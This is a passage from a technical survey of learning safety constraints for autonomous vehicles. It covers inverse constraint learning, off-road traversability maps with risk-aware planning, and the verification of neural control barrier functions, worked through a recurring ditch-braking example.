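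Identifying a constraint exactly takes a great many tasks. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must have reduced the expert's reward in each. For the ditch, with 100 distances, 100 speeds and 10 braking levels, that means 100,000 policies. They regard exact identification as too strong a goal and aim instead for good results on average over new tasks of the same kind. The number of tasks needed then grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many. However, an individual delivery can still end in the ditch even when the average result is good.

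### Claiming only what every explanation shares

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, handle the ambiguity by making weaker claims about the constraint. They assume that the algorithm knows the vehicle's dynamics, its control limits and the objective the driver was minimizing. They also assume that each demonstration is optimal or within a known factor of optimal. Any trajectory with the same start and goal but a lower objective value must then violate the unknown constraint, because otherwise the driver would have taken it.

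The algorithm samples these lower-cost trajectories and divides the space into cells. It then looks for ways to label the cells so that every cell on a demonstration is safe and every sampled trajectory contains at least one unsafe cell. To test a cell, it assumes the cell is safe and checks whether any labelling still fits. If none does, the cell is guaranteed to be unsafe, because the true labelling is one of those that fit. This guarantee assumes that the edges of the unsafe region line up with the grid and that the sampled trajectories skip no cells.

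A small example with 25 cells has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe regions. Four demonstrations alone leave 256 of them, and adding the lower-cost trajectories leaves 3. No further demonstration could distinguish between those three, because no task has a lower-cost path that passes through only one of the uncertain cells.

Chou and colleagues also prove a limit on what the algorithm can learn from safe demonstrations. If a vehicle moves at most 1 m per time step, the algorithm can establish at most the outermost metre of an obstacle as unsafe, and often less.

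The algorithm is therefore guaranteed never to mark safe ground as unsafe, but it can miss unsafe ground, so a vehicle that treats all the remaining ground as free could still drive into the ditch. A follow-up paper, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019), is more useful to a planner because its method sorts states into guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe and unsure. The method assumes a form for the unsafe region, such as a union of boxes. These guarantees fail if the real region needs more boxes than the engineer allowed, and the engineer cannot tell from the data how many are enough, since there may be obstacles that no demonstration came near.

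### Which set the demonstrations identify

Suppose the data were unlimited and the optimization perfect. One would expect inverse constraint learning to find the failure set, which here is the ditch itself. Qadri and colleagues prove that it finds the backward reachable tube instead, meaning all the states from which the expert's vehicle could no longer avoid the ditch. Their argument runs as follows:

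1. A safe expert never enters the failure set.
2. The expert therefore never enters the tube either, since that would end in failure.
3. A policy trained without any constraint, and rewarded for variety, visits every state at least occasionally.
4. The expert is equally varied within the constraint, and so visits every state outside the tube.
5. The classifier that best separates the two gives each state the score ĉ(s) = log( ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s) ), where ρ is how often each visits that state.

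After a single round, the score is infinite inside the tube, where ρ_expert is zero, and finite everywhere else, where both frequencies are positive. In the ditch example, no safe recording contains a vehicle in the ditch or one 5 m from the edge at 10 m/s, so the data give no grounds for treating the two states differently.

Two of these premises are doubtful for real driving. One is that a safe expert never enters the tube, which holds if the dynamics are certain. With disturbances, the tube allows for the worst case, which drivers seldom meet. If braking can be anything from 2 to 4 m/s², the tube at 10 m/s extends 25 m from the ditch, but a driver on gravel can get as close as 20 m at that speed and still stop. From this safe recording, the algorithm would learn that 20 m is a safe distance at 10 m/s, which is wrong on wet grass.

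The algorithm errs in the opposite direction when the expert does not visit every safe state, because it can treat the unvisited safe states as unsafe. A cautious driver who always brakes at 2 m/s² on gravel never gets closer than 25 m to an obstacle at 10 m/s, although 12.5 m would be enough to stop. The algorithm then learns a tube twice as deep as the real one. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is difficult to guarantee in practice and rely on many tasks to approach it.

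*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) includes an experiment that provides a clear test of coverage, although it was run for another purpose. The simulated point robot can stop instantly, so its tube is the obstacle itself, and anything else the algorithm marks as unsafe is an error. The 150 demonstrations clustered around the obstacle. The learned constraint included the obstacle but also marked the open space further away as unsafe.

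Qadri and colleagues' own experiment used a simulated Dubins car, a simplified vehicle whose state is its position and heading. The car had to reach various goals without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1. It rolls forward at a speed of 0.6, and its controller can change that speed by up to 1.5 in an agile version and 0.7 in a sluggish one, with the same limits on its turning rate. A disturbance can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can back away at 0.9, fast enough to resist the push. The sluggish car can back away at only 0.1, so it has to turn away early.

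Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations, ran the algorithm with three random seeds and computed the true tubes numerically on a grid of 8 million states (200 × 200 × 200). The sluggish car had both the larger tube and the larger learned constraint. They report an "empirical similarity" between the learned constraints and the tubes, and attribute the errors to limited coverage.

The evidence for this match is mostly visual. Qadri and colleagues show accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (four standard classification scores) only as bars in a chart, and according to the caption, these compare the learned constraint with the failure set, not the tube. The two sets nearly coincide for the agile car. For the sluggish car, a constraint that matched the tube perfectly would not score perfectly against the failure set, so the scores don't show how well the learned constraint matches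 the tube. The distinction may have gone unnoticed because earlier research commonly used agile systems, for which a learned tube looks just like the obstacle.

### Moving a constraint to another vehicle

A tube depends on the vehicle's brakes and steering, so a constraint learned from one vehicle may not suit another. Suppose an engineer records a vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² and learns its tube perfectly. The learned constraint is p > v²/8, which requires 12.5 m at 10 m/s. The engineer then uses this constraint to check the current state of a vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s². At 20 m and 10 m/s, the second vehicle passes the check but can no longer stop in time. If it starts braking only when the check fails, at 12.5 m, it enters the ditch at 7.1 m/s.

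In the first version of their paper, Qadri and colleagues concluded that a sluggish car trained with an agile car's constraint would likely enter unsafe regions. In the current version, they correct this for policies optimized on the new vehicle's own dynamics. A very agile vehicle's tube is nearly identical to the failure set, and a policy that avoids the failure set forever must also stay out of its own vehicle's tube.

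In the ditch example, the first vehicle doesn't need to be very agile. While the second vehicle brakes from speed v to a lower speed w, it covers (v² − w²)/4 metres. To satisfy the learned constraint throughout, it needs p − (v² − w²)/4 > w²/8, or p > v²/4 − w²/8. The requirement is strictest at w = 0, where it becomes p > v²/4, exactly the second vehicle's own stopping distance. The learned constraint therefore adds no excess caution here, although Qadri and colleagues expect some when the first vehicle is only moderately agile. The same is true whenever the first vehicle's tube lies entirely inside the second's, because a vehicle that stays out of the larger tube also stays out of the smaller one.

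This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead and its predictions use the vehicle's actual braking ability. With a two-second horizon, the second vehicle's planner would still accept 10 m/s at 21 m from the ditch. After two seconds of braking, the vehicle would be moving at 6 m/s with 5 m left, which satisfies the learned constraint's 4.5 m requirement, but it would need 9 m to stop.

Transfer in the other direction is safe but over-cautious. If the engineer learns p > v²/4 from the vehicle with weak brakes and installs it on the one with strong brakes, that vehicle must slow to 7.1 m/s by 12.5 m from the ditch, although it could safely travel at 10 m/s there. If its task requires it to enter states that the constraint forbids, the planning problem may have no solution.

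As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all of the constraints forbid, but they have not tested this. The intersection should approximate the failure set, from which an engineer could compute a tube for any new vehicle. For three vehicles that brake at 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the constraints at 10 m/s forbid being within 25, 12.5 and 6.25 m of an obstacle. Their intersection is 6.25 m, the constraint of the vehicle with the best brakes. Adding vehicles helps more if they are agile in different ways, for example if one stops quickly and another turns sharply.

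Another weakness of intersection is that if one constraint wrongly permits a state, the result permits it too. The vehicles must also share the same failure set, and off-road vehicles often don't. For example, AlphaTruck can clear the 60 mm root, but the tenth-scale research car can't. Intersecting their constraints would no longer mark the root as unsafe, so the car would hit it.

### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

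A learned constraint classifies states as safe or unsafe but doesn't specify which action a vehicle should take. Yang and Sibai therefore use it to train a control barrier function, a function B(s) that is non-negative on a safe region where the vehicle always has an allowed action that keeps it inside. Their method needs the dynamics, the demonstrations and a reference controller that heads for the goal, ignoring safety. Instead of training a policy in the inner step, the method runs the reference controller and changes its commands only as much as the current constraint requires.

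Once the learned constraint stops changing, the method uses it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trains a neural network to represent the barrier function B. Training penalizes violations of three conditions: B should be positive on safe states, B should be negative on unsafe states, and along safe stretches of a trajectory, B's rate of change should be at least −αB, where α is a positive constant. The third condition limits how fast B can fall as it approaches zero, which keeps the system from crossing the safety boundary if it always holds. Training checks the conditions only on sampled states, so it doesn't prove that they hold everywhere.

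Yang and Sibai compared the result with a network trained on the true labels:

| Simulated task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Successes, learned labels | Successes, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Dubins car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

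They call the two comparable, which is fair for the pendulum but not for the quadrotor. This four-rotor drone hit the ground 11 times as often with learned labels. Part of the gap comes from a shortcut that picks actions from a coarse grid during training. Without the shortcut, the drone's collision rate falls to 9.3%, but training takes about 25% longer. Two older methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations had collision rates of 66% and 75% on this task.

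The results also depend heavily on the threshold score above which the method classifies a state as unsafe. Yang and Sibai set this threshold separately for each task, between 0.3 and 0.6, and suggest searching for the best value on validation data. But counting failures in validation requires someone who can recognize them, and the method is meant for cases where the failure set is hard to specify.

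Other researchers have changed what the algorithm learns or what it must know beforehand. *ILCL* (2025) infers temporal-logic formulas, which an engineer can read. In new environments, robots using the learned formulas had an average violation rate of 7.8%.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, extend the use of higher-reward trajectories to vehicles without a known dynamics model. They fit a model to the safe demonstrations, alter the expert's actions slightly over a short window and use the model to predict the outcome. If the predicted outcome has a higher reward than the expert's, the method treats that window as unsafe.

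With an optimal expert and perfect predictions, every such window contains a violation. Merely driving into the tube doesn't qualify, because the calculation assigns minus infinity to any end state with no safe continuation. The ideal version of the method therefore identifies the failure set rather than the tube. The practical version distinguishes the two less clearly, because it raises the average constraint value over the whole window, including the states that lead up to the violation.

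Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots. It reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with an earlier method that also needs recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. On one walking robot, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 time steps, but on another there were still 15.3. The method assumes the reward is known, and its inferences depend on how well the model predicts motion in situations the demonstrations don't cover. For example, a model fitted only to drives on gravel will predict that a vehicle brakes on wet grass as it does on gravel.

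## Learning where a vehicle can drive off-road

Off the road, a vehicle's software has to predict the traversability of the ground before the vehicle reaches it. It does this from camera images and lidar points, usually producing a map seen from above. Each square cell holds an estimate such as wheel slip, roughness, overall cost or maximum speed. A planner like AlphaTruck's then uses the map to score candidate paths.

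### Building the map and filling its gaps

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for a full-size all-terrain vehicle. The system divides the space around the vehicle into small boxes. In each box, it stores heights measured by the lidar and visual features from a large pretrained image model. It then flattens the boxes into a 100 m by 100 m map with cells 0.4 m wide. Starting in three dimensions helps under trees. In one example, a version that started from a flat map marked a trail as blocked because a branch hung over it.

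Many cells are empty at first, because the lidar can't measure the ground behind a bush or at the bottom of a ditch. A neural network fills them in, a task known as inpainting. For each moment of a recorded drive, the software builds one map from the measurements so far and a fuller one that includes later measurements. The network learns to predict the fuller map from the earlier one, so nobody has to label the data by hand. On held-out ground at the main test site, inpainting brought the planner's paths closer to an expert driver's, cutting a standard measure of the distance between them from 1.77 to 1.39. At a second site, it fell from 1.54 to 1.40.

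Inpainting estimates the shape of unseen ground, and an estimate that averages the possible surfaces can hide a ditch. If the ground beyond a visible bank is equally likely to be 0.3 m higher or 0.3 m lower, the average surface is level, yet both possible surfaces contain a 0.3 m step. *ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026) therefore samples many possible surfaces, computes the cost of each and gives the planner the mean cost plus 1.645 standard deviations. In simulation, a robot using this method succeeded in more than 90% of runs on different terrains, compared with fewer than 40% for a baseline.

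### Rules, experience and expert driving

The oldest way to turn a map into costs is to write rules. Zuo and colleagues measure slope, roughness and step height around each point, divide each by a limit chosen for the robot and take a weighted average, g. The cost is 2g³/(1 + g³), which is 0.22 when all three measures are at half their limits, 1 at the limits and 1.78 at twice the limits. An engineer can read and adjust such a rule, and it needs no training data.

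Tall grass is hard to distinguish from solid obstacles by geometry alone. Lidar pulses bounce off the tips of the grass as well as the soil, so half a metre of grass can produce the same step height as a half-metre rock. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) notes that methods relying mainly on geometry may give the two similar traversability scores.

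A camera can tell grass from rock, but the category alone doesn't show whether a vehicle can cross. *STONE Dataset* (2026) includes a scene with low plants that a robot can cross and a dense bush that it can't, both in the class "vegetation". Height maps can also mislead. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (Dong, Papalia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which fallen leaves blend into the ground in a height map, making a risky approach look smoother than the safe one.

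Costs can also come from the vehicle's own experience. Engineers record how much it shakes, tilts or slips on a patch of ground, then train a network to predict this from sensor data collected before the vehicle got there. One measure they use is traction, the ratio of achieved to commanded speed. A vehicle that moves at 2 m/s through mud when its controller commands 4 m/s has a traction of 0.5. The network can learn that grass is harmless because its training data includes drives through grass.

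Models trained on driving experience can also capture differences that a single number per cell can't represent. *DGT-Map* (2026) learns a separate cost for each direction of travel and each vehicle in its training data. In simulations by Dong and colleagues, a planner whose risk estimates depended on the angle of approach crossed a 40 m boulder field in 91% of runs, compared with 73% for a baseline. But engineers can't collect driving data on terrain that would destroy a full-size vehicle, such as cliffs, so the most dangerous ground is missing from the data.

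Demonstrations by expert drivers help fill that gap, because a good driver crosses the grass and avoids the cliff. But they have the same ambiguity as in inverse constraint learning, since ground the driver never crossed may be dangerous or merely out of the way.

### Costs and speed limits from expert driving

Triest and colleagues recorded about four hours of expert driving at two sites, covering all four seasons. TravSUITE uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn from part of the main site's recordings, and the team kept the rest for testing. The software cuts the recordings into 50 m segments and treats the end of each segment as the goal. The planner looks for the best path to that goal under the current cost map. Training then raises the cost of cells that only the planner's path crosses and lowers the cost of cells that only the expert's path crosses. After many repetitions, the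 planner drives roughly as the expert did.

The same network predicts a maximum speed for each cell. Its target is the expert's speed in the cells the expert crossed, and zero in a sample of the others, with a small weight. The planner combines the two maps by choosing the path with the lowest score:

score = Σ [ C(x) + K₁ · (1 if the speed at x exceeds S(x), otherwise 0) ] + K₂ · (distance from the path's end to the goal)

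C(x) is the cost and S(x) is the speed limit at each point x on the path. K₂ is an ordinary weight, but K₁ is close to infinite, so a path that breaks a speed limit anywhere scores worse than every path that doesn't, regardless of cost or distance.

This works as a constraint only when at least one candidate path satisfies it. Suppose the utility vehicle is moving at 10 m/s when the map shows a 5 m/s limit starting 15 m ahead. Slowing to 5 m/s takes (10² − 5²)/(2 × 4) = 9.4 m on gravel but 18.75 m on wet grass. On the grass, every candidate path breaks the limit, so the planner can only pick the least bad one.

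The speed limit also depends on how fast the expert chose to drive, so a cautious expert makes it unnecessarily low. In the field trials, Triest and colleagues used the mean of the predicted speed distribution, which is closer to an expert's typical speed than to an upper bound. They also set K₁ to zero to keep training stable, so the network learned its costs without the speed limits used in the field.

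### Planning for the bad cases

For each cell, the network predicts a probability distribution over 32 possible costs between 0 and 5, but the planner needs a single number. The mean can hide a small chance of a very high cost. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes. At level 0.8, it is the mean of the worst 20%, and at level 0 it is the ordinary mean.

Suppose the utility vehicle can follow a gravel track with a certain cost of 2 or cut through tall grass, where the cost has an 80% chance of being 1, a 10% chance of being 3 and a 10% chance of being 5. The two higher costs represent a rock or a ditch hidden under the grass.

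| Measure | Gravel track | Tall grass |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (level 0) | 2 | 1.6 |
| Worst half (level 0.5) | 2 | 2.2 |
| Worst fifth (level 0.8) | 2 | 4 |

A planner that uses the mean drives through the grass, and one that uses CVaR at level 0.8 takes the track. The choice flips at level 0.4, where the grass also scores 2. (Some researchers, including Dong and colleagues, number the levels the other way round, so that 0.2 means the worst 20%.)

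TravSUITE changes the level while driving. Each update raises it by 0.02 if the vehicle is moving faster than 5 m/s and lowers it by 0.02 if slower than 2 m/s, within a range of 0 to 0.8. The vehicle therefore takes less risk at speed and more when it is making little progress. In the example, if the level starts at 0.8 and updates five times a second, a slow vehicle will switch from the track to the grass after about four seconds, even though it has no new information about the grass. On the real course, the level stayed at 0.8 most of the time and dropped to between 0.2 and 0.5 in a few areas of denser vegetation.

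CVaR protects only against dangers to which the network assigns some probability. If a patch of grass contains a rock but the network assigns all its probability to a cost of 1, the CVaR is 1 at every risk level.

### The trials in the snow

Triest and colleagues tested four versions of the software on a course of about 1.4 km at their main site, where all of the training data came from. There was a fair amount of snow, and the route mixed trails, vegetation and man-made obstacles. A safety operator took over if a collision looked imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. The results consist of one row per version, apparently from one run each:

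| Version | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs, no CVaR | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s | 7.66 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost formula, tuned on expert driving | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s | 7.72 m/s |
| Smaller network without inpainting | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s | 6.84 m/s |
| Learned costs with CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s | 7.16 m/s |

The paper's abstract credits inpainting and risk estimation with "80% fewer navigation errors" and 5% faster driving, but doesn't define an error. Adding collisions to interventions would give the 80%, with a total of 5 for the network without inpainting and 1 for the version with CVaR. But the interventions already include the collisions, so this sum counts one collision twice. Interventions alone fell from 4 to 1, or by 75%. The 5% matches the rise in top speed, while average speed rose by about 4%.

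The comparison also depends on the choice of baseline. The hand-designed formula also needed one intervention and averaged 16% faster than the version with CVaR, although its intervention was for a collision. At these speeds a run takes about five minutes, and a difference of one or two interventions in a single run could be due to chance.

The planner's behavior at a group of traffic cones is more informative because it shows how the method works. The training data contained no cones, and without CVaR the planner drew a path straight through them. When it used CVaR, the uncertainty about the unfamiliar objects raised the penalty for driving through them enough that the vehicle left the trail and went around them on the grass.

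### When speed changes what is safe

A cost map can unintentionally favor driving fast through dangerous terrain. If a planner adds a fixed cost for every time step in a rough patch, crossing the patch at 10 m/s adds half the total cost of crossing it at 5 m/s. In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) remove this bias on a full-size off-road vehicle by multiplying most terrain costs by the distance covered in each step. They also keep some explicit speed limits, including one that falls from 6 to 2 m/s as the vehicle's predicted sideways tilt grows from about 9° to 17°. They kept this rule because vegetation on slopes distorts the height map, which can make the planner too aggressive.

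Rollover is harder to capture with a simple limit, such as the cap on sideways acceleration that many planners use. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026) note that the cap for their test vehicle would be 5.0 m/s², but the soil at their site had a friction coefficient of about 0.4, so the tyres would slide at roughly 3.9 m/s². The vehicle could never reach the cap, but ruts and bumps could still roll it over. TravSUITE's planner had a similar cap of 5 m/s², which tyres on snow seldom reach.

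Baxter and colleagues instead use the energy needed to tip the vehicle over, which depends on how far its centre of gravity must rise to be directly above the wheels on one side. For the earlier example, with wheels 1.6 m apart and a centre of gravity 1.2 m high, the rise is 24 cm on level ground but only 4 cm on a 20° side slope. The planner simulates the suspension and tries to keep the margin positive, so a wheel may briefly leave the ground.

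They compared this planner with one using the acceleration cap in 9,900 simulated runs at 5 to 10 m/s. Wherever the rollover rates clearly differed, the new planner's was lower. Each planner also drove a full-size vehicle in 24 runs at 4 to 5.5 m/s. The only takeover was during a run with the acceleration-cap planner, after the vehicle slid towards trees. Both planners often failed at the highest simulated speeds. The experiment held speed constant, so the planners could steer but not slow down.

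Slowing down isn't always the answer, though. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*, study ditches that trap a slow vehicle but that a faster one can jump. For each cell, their network predicts three numbers that define a cost for every speed v:

T(v) = A · exp( −(v − μ)² / (2σ²) ).

A is the highest cost, μ is the speed at which it occurs and σ sets how quickly the cost falls on either side of μ. With A = 1, μ = 3 m/s and σ = 1.5 m/s, the cost of crossing a ditch is 0.25 at 0.5 m/s, 1 at 3 m/s and 0.07 at 6.5 m/s. Crawling through is tolerable, a moderate speed is worst and jumping is best. A map of maximum speeds can't express this, because the vehicle also needs a minimum speed to jump the ditch.

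To get training data, the team drove over the same ground at several speeds and scored each run on rollover risk (weighted 80%), time (10%) and energy (10%). In simulated obstacle tests, the system cut detours by 75% on average compared with a version whose planning costs ignored speed. In a test on a one-fifth-scale car, the system had the car jump a snow-filled ditch and finish in 2.0 seconds, while the other version drove around the ditch and took 5.0 seconds. When the planner's settings kept the car slow, the system also avoided the ditch.

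The bell-shaped curve lets the network estimate costs at untested speeds. This is useful, but it is also the weak point, because Zhao and colleagues call the curve a simplified assumption and collected real data only up to 6.5 m/s to protect the car. If the network overestimates how safe a jump is, the error becomes apparent only once the car is in the air.

### From a cost to a constraint

All of these planners can choose a dangerous path if the reward is large enough. In TravSUITE's training settings, the highest cost at one point on a path is 5, and K₂ is also 5 per metre. Ending 10 m closer to the goal therefore offsets passing through ten points of maximum cost. In ProTrav's formula, the cost at any point stays below 2, however high the cliff.

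The usual remedy is a very large penalty. Baxter and colleagues assign a penalty of a million cost units per second at the point where the vehicle would tip over. Touching an obstacle carries the same penalty, so when the planner can't avoid both, it trades one against the other. Naik and Ramayarapu (2025), in *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs*, propose putting the limits in a separate monitor rather than in the planner. The monitor checks each planned motion for rollover and for sinking into soft soil, and slows or stops the vehicle if the risk is too high.

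Gupta and Xiao (2025), in *T-CBF*, build the limit into the planner as a control barrier function learned from terrain. They manually drove a one-tenth-scale robot over rocks and collected more than 4,000 observations, half of them unsafe. A state counted as unsafe if the robot pitched or rolled too far, or if it barely moved despite a strong command. The last condition counts getting stuck as a failure even without a collision. They trained a network to compute a value h from a height map of the nearby ground, where h should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The planner minimizes effort, distance to the goal and tilt, but can only choose actions whose predicted outcome satisfies a condition on h. When the team deliberately routed the robot across impassable rocks, it stopped in front of them. Under two earlier planners, it drove on and got stuck or toppled.

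The physical tests used a 3.1 m by 5 m bed of rocks up to 0.6 m high, with ten runs per planner at each of three difficulty levels. The robot with the barrier function succeeded in all 30 runs, compared with 26 and 23 for the two earlier planners. A run counted as a success if the robot stayed upright and able to move, even if it stopped short of its goal. In simulation, where success meant reaching the goal, the success rate was 60.7% with the barrier function, slightly above the 58.2% of the better earlier planner. Gupta and Xiao attribute the small margin partly to wheel slip on unfamiliar surfaces and to training only on real-world data.

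They state that the tests are not a formal proof, and that sensor noise, localization errors and the learned network may keep the theoretical guarantee from holding on a real robot. The condition on h also has a gap. As printed, it requires h at the next step plus α times h now to be at least zero, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and h is 1, the next value can be −0.5, so even with a perfect network and a perfect prediction, the robot could step into a state the network classes as unsafe.

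## Proving that a learned safety certificate is valid

Gupta and Xiao's learned condition could let a robot step from a state it classed as safe into one it classed as unsafe. A valid control barrier function rules this out. It is a function B(s) of the state that meets two conditions:

1. Every state with B(s) ≥ 0 lies outside the failure set.
2. At every state with B(s) ≥ 0, some allowed action makes dB/dt ≥ −αB(s), where α is a positive constant.

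The states with B(s) ≥ 0 form the claimed safe region, and dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the machine moves. The second condition lets B fall while it is large, but not once it reaches zero. A machine that starts in the region and always takes actions that meet this condition therefore never leaves the region. By the first condition, it also never reaches a failure.

### Checking the ditch by hand

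On gravel, the utility vehicle can brake at up to 4 m/s², so it can stop from speed v in v²/8 metres. This suggests the barrier B = p − v²/8, where p is the distance to the ditch. If B ≥ 0, then p is at least v²/8, which is positive whenever the vehicle is moving. The only failure state in the region B ≥ 0 is therefore a vehicle standing still exactly at the edge. Subtracting a few centimetres from B removes that state, so the first condition holds.

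For the second condition, suppose the vehicle brakes at a rate u. The distance shrinks at rate v, and v²/8 shrinks at rate vu/4, so

dB/dt = −v + vu/4.

Full braking (u = 4) makes dB/dt zero, which is at least −αB whenever B ≥ 0, so the barrier is valid. It doesn't require full braking everywhere. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the inequality allows coasting until the vehicle is 22.5 m from the ditch, then requires at least 1 m/s² of braking at 20 m and the full 4 m/s² at 12.5 m.

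On wet grass, u cannot exceed 2 m/s², so the highest achievable dB/dt is −v/2. At 12.5 m and 10 m/s, B is zero and falls at 5 m/s even under full braking, so no allowed action satisfies the inequality. The proof is valid, but it assumes the vehicle can brake at 4 m/s², so its conclusion is false on wet grass.

The inequality can also hold at a state from which the vehicle can no longer stop in time. At 20 m and 10 m/s on wet grass, B is 7.5 and full braking gives dB/dt = −5, which satisfies the requirement of at least −7.5, but the vehicle needs 25 m to stop. Satisfying the inequality at one state only helps if the vehicle can keep satisfying it afterward, and here it soon can't. The guarantee comes from checking every state in the region.

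### Why a trained barrier is only a candidate

For most robots, nobody can write down a barrier as simple as the one for the ditch, so researchers train a neural network to represent B. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) train their network much as Yang and Sibai did, by penalizing violations of the barrier conditions on sampled states. The average penalty can be low even if a few samples violate the conditions, and it doesn't prove that the conditions hold at the states between samples.

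Such violations are common. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, checked 24 neural certificates for four simulated systems and found seven invalid. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, used an unverified neural barrier as a baseline on a simulated vehicle, which stayed safe in only 46.4% of 1,000 runs.

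More simulation is a poor substitute for a proof when failures are rare. In another of Nath and colleagues' experiments, a drone following a path past an obstacle collided in seven of a million simulations. At that rate, an engineer who ran 100,000 simulations would have about an even chance of seeing no collisions.

### Searching for a counterexample

An engineer can check a candidate with a *satisfiability solver*, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Here the formula describes a state that breaks the conditions. For the ditch on gravel, the solver searches for a distance and a speed with B ≥ 0 at which even full braking gives dB/dt < −αB. No such pair exists, so the second condition holds. With braking limited to 2 m/s², the solver could return p = 12.5 m and v = 10 m/s as a counterexample.

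As Ren and colleagues explain, the solver Z3 can determine whether a violation exists if the formula contains only polynomials. Steering usually introduces sines and cosines, for which researchers use another solver, dReal. If dReal reports no violation, this proves that none exists. If it reports a violation, it has found one only to within a chosen numerical tolerance, so the apparent violation may be a rounding effect.

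Solvers also scale badly. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) note in *SEEV* that solvers such as dReal can typically handle only three-dimensional systems or small networks. A system's dimension is the number of quantities in its state, so the ditch example has two dimensions.

### Checking a network piece by piece

Exact methods rely on the structure of ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is linear, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. Proving that the machine can stay inside the region requires checking only the pieces where B crosses zero, because the machine can leave only there. B has a constant slope on each piece, which makes it much easier to check that some action keeps B from falling.

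The creases need separate treatment, because B has no single slope there. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, illustrate this with a system whose state has two parts, x₁ and x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂.

The candidate barrier is B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, so the claimed safe region is a diamond. The action u is unbounded, and on every flat side of the diamond some value of u keeps the system inside. But at the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the right side requires u ≤ −5 and the left side requires u ≥ 5, so no action satisfies both. There, x₂ grows at a rate of 5 whatever u is, so the system leaves through the corner.

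The corner is a single point, so random sampling would almost certainly miss it, but it affects much of the region. If the system starts in the diamond with x₂ above 0.2, x₂ grows until the system leaves the diamond.

Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper gave the first exact conditions that cover such corners, but checking them takes a lot of computation. Their method examines every combination of pieces that meet at the boundary, and ten pieces that share a point have 1,023 combinations.

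SEEV reduced this work in 2024. During training, it penalizes the network for switching different units on and off along the boundary, which leaves fewer pieces to check. The verifier finds one boundary piece, then reaches all the others by moving from neighbour to neighbour, flipping one unit at a time. It tries quick tests first and solves the full problem only where they fail. For a six-dimensional spacecraft model, the strongest training penalty cut the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the safe region. On an eight-dimensional system, SEEV finished in 22.4 seconds or less, while the 2023 method, dReal and Z3 each ran for more than three hours without finishing. But the networks for these two systems had only two to four layers of 8 or 16 units.

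In late 2025, Ren and colleagues proved that for systems whose controller is already fixed, it is enough to check each piece that contains a full stretch of the boundary, without examining combinations of pieces. If the machine's motion never lowers B on any of those pieces, the machine cannot leave the certificate's region. If the motion lowers B at even one boundary point, the certificate is invalid.

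Ren and colleagues describe this method as the first that can prove a ReLU certificate invalid. SEEV already returned counterexamples and added them to its training data, so the method is less novel than that suggests. Still, it determined whether all 24 certificates were valid, while the 2023 method verified only five.

### Bounding whole regions of states

*Linear bound propagation* gives up exactness to handle larger networks and smooth activation functions. Within a small region of states, it encloses each curved part of the calculation between two straight lines. Propagating these lines through the network gives linear lower and upper bounds on B over that region.

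The ditch barrier shows how this works, with v²/8 as the curved part. For speeds from 8 to 10 m/s, the straight line through the end points gives the lower bound

B ≥ p − 2.25v + 10.

The bound is exact at 8 and 10 m/s and 0.125 m too low at 9 m/s. If the checker splits the range at 9 m/s and uses a separate line for each half, the largest error falls to about 0.03 m. Far from the boundary, even a crude bound is enough to show whether B is positive, so the checker needs small regions only near the boundary.

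The second condition is harder because it multiplies the network's slope by the vehicle's dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues contribute a way to bound the slope too. They also replace the dynamics with linear approximations whose largest error they can calculate. The verifier combines everything into bounds on dB/dt + αB, which must be at least zero. If the lower bound is at least zero throughout a region, the inequality holds at every state in it. If the bounds establish a violation, the candidate is invalid. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region along its longest edge and tries again. The regions are triangles in two dimensions and their equivalents in higher ones, so a linear bound always reaches its lowest value at a corner, where it is easy to find.

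They compared the method with dReal on identical networks:

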